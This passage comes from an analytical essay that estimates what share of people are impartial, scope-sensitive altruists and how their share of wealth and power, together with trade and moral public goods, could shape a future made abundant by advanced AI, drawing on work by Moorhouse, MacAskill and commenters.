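joint share = (share who are altruistic and scope-sensitive) × (share of *those people* who are impartial)

The best data on the first factor come from the 534 American online workers who completed both of Caviola's scales. Of these, 14% averaged at least 5 on both scales, and 2.8% averaged at least 6 on both.

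Nobody has measured the second factor, since no study gave the economists' money task to people who score high on both scales. In the general public, 26% split the money equally every time. The share is probably larger among high scorers, because one of the statements they agreed with is about making sacrifices for people they will never meet. But it may not be much larger, because people who treated strangers and friends alike didn't donate more in total than others. A range of 26% to 60% seems reasonable, with the top end applying to a moderate standard that lets people favour their families.

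The last step is to estimate how many of these people would make real sacrifices to act on their attitudes. The best available evidence comes from quite different kinds of behaviour. When students discussed the ethics of meat, their purchases changed half as much as their opinions, in percentage points. About 6% of the New York students who called themselves members of the effective altruism community could give a credible account of any involvement. The middle estimate below uses 17%, roughly the geometric mean of 6% and 50%.

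| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on both scales | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Share who pass | 2.8% | 14% | 14% |
| Genuine cases that the test catches | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Other people it wrongly passes | 1.5% | 5% | 2% |
| Share after correction | 1.5% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| Share of those who are impartial | 26% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those who act on it | 6% | 17% | 50% |
| **Joint share** | **0.02%** | **0.7%** | **4%** |

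That is about 230, 7,200 or 41,000 people per million adults. The 1.5% false-positive rate in the strict column corresponds to the eight surplus people who may have clicked 6 or 7 for every question on the page. The other error rates are guesses. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% would cut the middle estimate by about half.

The loose estimate is about 175 times the strict one. Changing the cutoff and its error rate accounts for a factor of nine, the discount for conduct for a factor of eight, and impartiality for just over two. Researchers who want to narrow the range would therefore learn more by following up high scorers to see what they do than by running another survey on how people divide money between friends and strangers.

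The pledge figures offer a rough check on these estimates. At most ten in a million adults in rich countries have pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can. If 1% of the people in the middle estimate understand what effective altruism is, as in the general population, there are 72 informed altruists per million, and at most one in seven has pledged. The true fraction would be lower still, because people with the trait are surely more likely than others to have come across the movement. Some of them may be too poor to pledge, or may give without pledging, but the check still suggests that the middle estimate is somewhat too high and the loose one much too high. At the same 1% rate, the strict estimate implies only two or three informed altruists per million, fewer than the ten who may have pledged. It would fit ten pledgers only if people with the trait were several times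 more likely than others to know about the movement.

All three estimates cover concern for people alive today. In the sample that rated every group in the four circles, also requiring concern for animals and future people cut the share by almost 90%. The same cut would reduce the middle estimate to about 0.1%. The real drop is probably smaller, because the expansive altruism scale already includes questions about both groups.

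### From people to power

A group's share of the population can be very different from its share of wealth. In the town of 1,000 adults from the first section, nine are altruists who pass every test. Suppose one resident owns half of the town's wealth and the other 999 split the rest equally. The altruists own 50.4% of the wealth if the rich resident is one of the nine, and 0.45% if she isn't.

When inequality is less extreme, the estimate depends more on altruists' average wealth than on the wealth of any one altruist. If altruists are half as rich as other people on average, 0.7% of the population owns about 0.35% of the wealth, and if they are twice as rich, they own about 1.4%. Altruists might be poorer, because people who give money away have less left and because the elite students who played the dictator game kept more for themselves than other Americans did. They might also be richer,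 since large surveys found that people of higher social class donated a larger percentage of their income.

Altruists may also save more. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who care about future recipients as much as present ones have a reason to invest now and help more people later. If their wealth grew by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4%, the ratio between the two would be 2.6 times as high after a century. But the most important decisions might come too early for this to matter, and entirely selfish people can also be patient investors.

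If only a few people hold power, there may be no altruists among them. If *n* power-holders are picked at random from a population in which a share *p* are altruists, the chance that none of them is an altruist is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share with the trait | 10 power-holders | 100 power-holders | 1,000 power-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (loose) | 66% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
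| 0.7% (middle) | 93% | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.02% (strict) | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Power-holders aren't a random sample. They promote friends and relatives, and hire people who think as they do. If 3% of people were altruists, and a hundred power-holders came from ten circles in which everyone within a circle had the same values, the chance of finding no altruist among them would be 74%, rather than the 5% for a random sample. People who want power may also tend to have worse values, as OscarD suggests in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025).

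OscarD also points out that randomly selecting a small group doesn't change altruists' expected share of power. If 3% of people are altruists, a group of ten power-holders usually includes none, but occasionally includes one who holds a tenth of the power, so altruists' average share is still 3%. A small group is worse only if the first few percent of power that altruists hold do more good than the next few. For example, if the good they achieve is proportional to the square root of their share of power, ten random power-holders would achieve, on average, about half as much good as a population in which altruists reliably held 3%. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had intended.

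The people whose values matter most could be a very small group. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, whose characters are currently shaped by a few people at each leading company. He would like AI advisers to help users reflect on their values without pushing a particular moral theory. If such advisers worked, some people who fail every test today might pass after a few years of good advice, and the values of the advisers' designers would matter more than the number of altruists among the users.

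### What people might do with a surplus

Even people who are only slightly altruistic might give away most of a vast fortune. Moorhouse and MacAskill model this as *U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what a person spends on herself, *y* is what she spends on others, and *f* flattens out as *x* grows. A second house adds less to her life than the first, but she cares as much about saving the thousandth child as she did about saving the first.

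For example, suppose *f*(*x*) is 2,000 times the square root of *x*, in dollars. The first dollars she spends on herself are worth far more to her than dollars spent on others, but once she has spent $1 million on herself, the next dollar is worth the same to her either way. She spends everything beyond that on others.

| Her resources | Spent on herself | Spent on others |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 100% | 0% |
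| $2 million | 50% | 50% |
| $10 million | 10% | 90% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Her values are the same in every row. If she cared only a tenth as much about others, she would keep the first $100 million but still give away 90% of $1 billion. So if advanced AI made everyone extremely rich, people who now score far too low to count as altruists might spend most of their resources on other people.

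Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such wealth would be spent on whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, but they doubt that those wants would be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want bigger monuments than a rival. Suppose that, in the example, each dollar spent on monuments is worth 1.01 to the woman, and each dollar spent on others is worth 1. She would spend a little under $1 million on ordinary comforts and everything else on monuments, so a very slight preference for an insatiable selfish want would reduce her giving to zero.

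Ideological wants may be insatiable too, and a fortune spent on spreading a mistaken doctrine might not help anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill also estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, and that these donations make up perhaps 20% to 50% of their spending. They reasonably call this weak evidence, because billionaires could still use their savings for either altruistic or selfish ends. They expect abundance to raise the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but they don't think it makes that share likely to exceed half.

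OscarD suggested that richer and happier people might at least have more time to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but cited the very rich as evidence that thinking about ethics still competes with other ways of spending leisure time.

### A minority with something to trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in our own galaxy, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. Advanced AI might make such deals easier by finding them, reducing the effort of negotiating, and enforcing contracts.

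The minority in this scenario can be as small as one in a million people, or about 8,000 today, weighted by how much power they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill chose this rough lower limit rather than deriving it. Even the strict estimate, 230 in a million, is far above it. But their minority consists of people who would come to hold the correct moral view and then devote most of their resources to the good, whatever it turned out to be. If only one in ten people in the middle estimate fitted that description, there would still be about 720 in a million. The woman who gives only in her home town but keeps questioning her views might also belong to this minority.

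How much a minority can buy depends on the price. Suppose treating digital minds well would cost their owners 0.1% of their resources. A minority with 1% of all resources could pay every other owner to do it and keep about 90% of what it had. A minority with a millionth of all resources could pay only one owner in a thousand. A group that small could change the whole world only if other people had to give up almost nothing, or if they also cared a little about the result.

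Scope-insensitive people make good trading partners because they are easy to satisfy. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person who needs only their "neck of the woods" to be how they want it and the rest of the future to avoid anything morally repugnant. Such a person could let others use distant galaxies while giving up little they care about. Widespread scope insensitivity therefore lowers the count of scope-sensitive altruists, but it could help those altruists get more of what they want through trade. That benefit is uncertain because a person who needs very little may still insist on half of the resources.

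Trade is much harder between groups that both want as much as possible. For example, two groups that each want to fill the universe with temples to their own god have little to offer each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists' share of the people with such unlimited wants will be about ten times their share of the population, because few other people have such wants today. On the middle estimate, that would be about 7%. Great wealth could lower this share by giving many selfish people unlimited wants as well.

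Threats could also destroy much of the value. An unscrupulous group could threaten to create suffering unless the altruists give in to its demands, and then carry out the threat. If threats used up 1% of all resources, and good and bad outcomes counted equally, the future would lose at most two percentage points of its value. If bad outcomes counted a hundred times as much, that 1% would make the future worse than nothing. Majorities could also ban whatever the minority most wants to create.

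A minority might achieve more by persuasion than by trade. OscarD suggests that people who seek the good could turn a whole society over many generations, like a slow, steady tug on an oil tanker. But Moorhouse worries that false moral ideas might spread better than true ones, even among people who reason well.

The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), thinks we should focus on futures in which wealth, better reasoning and bargaining reliably lead people to good outcomes. If value is so fragile that nearly everything has to go right, he argues, even a tenfold improvement would leave almost all of the possible value unachieved. Preventing a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship would then matter more. MacAskill largely agreed, but added that improving a fragile future may still be worthwhile if only about five things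 have to go right, rather than a hundred. In the futures that Shulman emphasises, the number of altruists today matters less, because many other people would come to share their aims.

### When many people care a little

Later work suggests that many weak altruists could matter more than a few strong ones. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers goods, such as the relief of distant poverty, that many people value for moral reasons but not enough to pay for alone. In its main example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion. Each can buy ordinary comforts, simulated copies of themselves, or a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values a dollar spent on copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

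| Who decides | Ordinary comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If everyone agrees to contribute, each dollar a person gives up brings $10 billion to the shared good. That is worth twice as much to her as a dollar spent on copies of herself, so she accepts the deal even though she would fail any test of altruism in the previous sections. With fewer than 5 billion people, she would refuse. On this model, a researcher should count people who care about strangers at all, and the cutoffs of 5 and 6 on the questionnaires would exclude nearly all of them.

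But each person would rather keep her own dollar and let the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails as soon as one person refuses. If only 90% of people need to sign, each can hope that enough others will. Forethought therefore favours distributing power widely, under governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods. That fits the surveys in which people said they would support a global climate scheme that cost them money, as long as others paid too. It fits less well with the finding that the French were less even-handed with public money than with their own.

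People might also agree to promote the wrong thing. Someone who values her country's welfare 100 times as much as humanity's would rather join a billion compatriots in promoting their country's welfare than join 10 billion people in promoting humanity's. The many people who treat compatriots alike but put them ahead of foreigners could form such a coalition. Some coalitions might even pay for things that are worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment.

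The model also fails if people spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goods whatever the price, which Forethought says is how people typically behave today. Agreements would then change nothing. Suppose everyone is equally rich, the 0.7% of people who are strong altruists in the middle estimate spend half of their resources on shared goods, and everyone else spends 2%. Shared goods would receive 2.3% of all resources, with only about a seventh of that coming from strong altruists.
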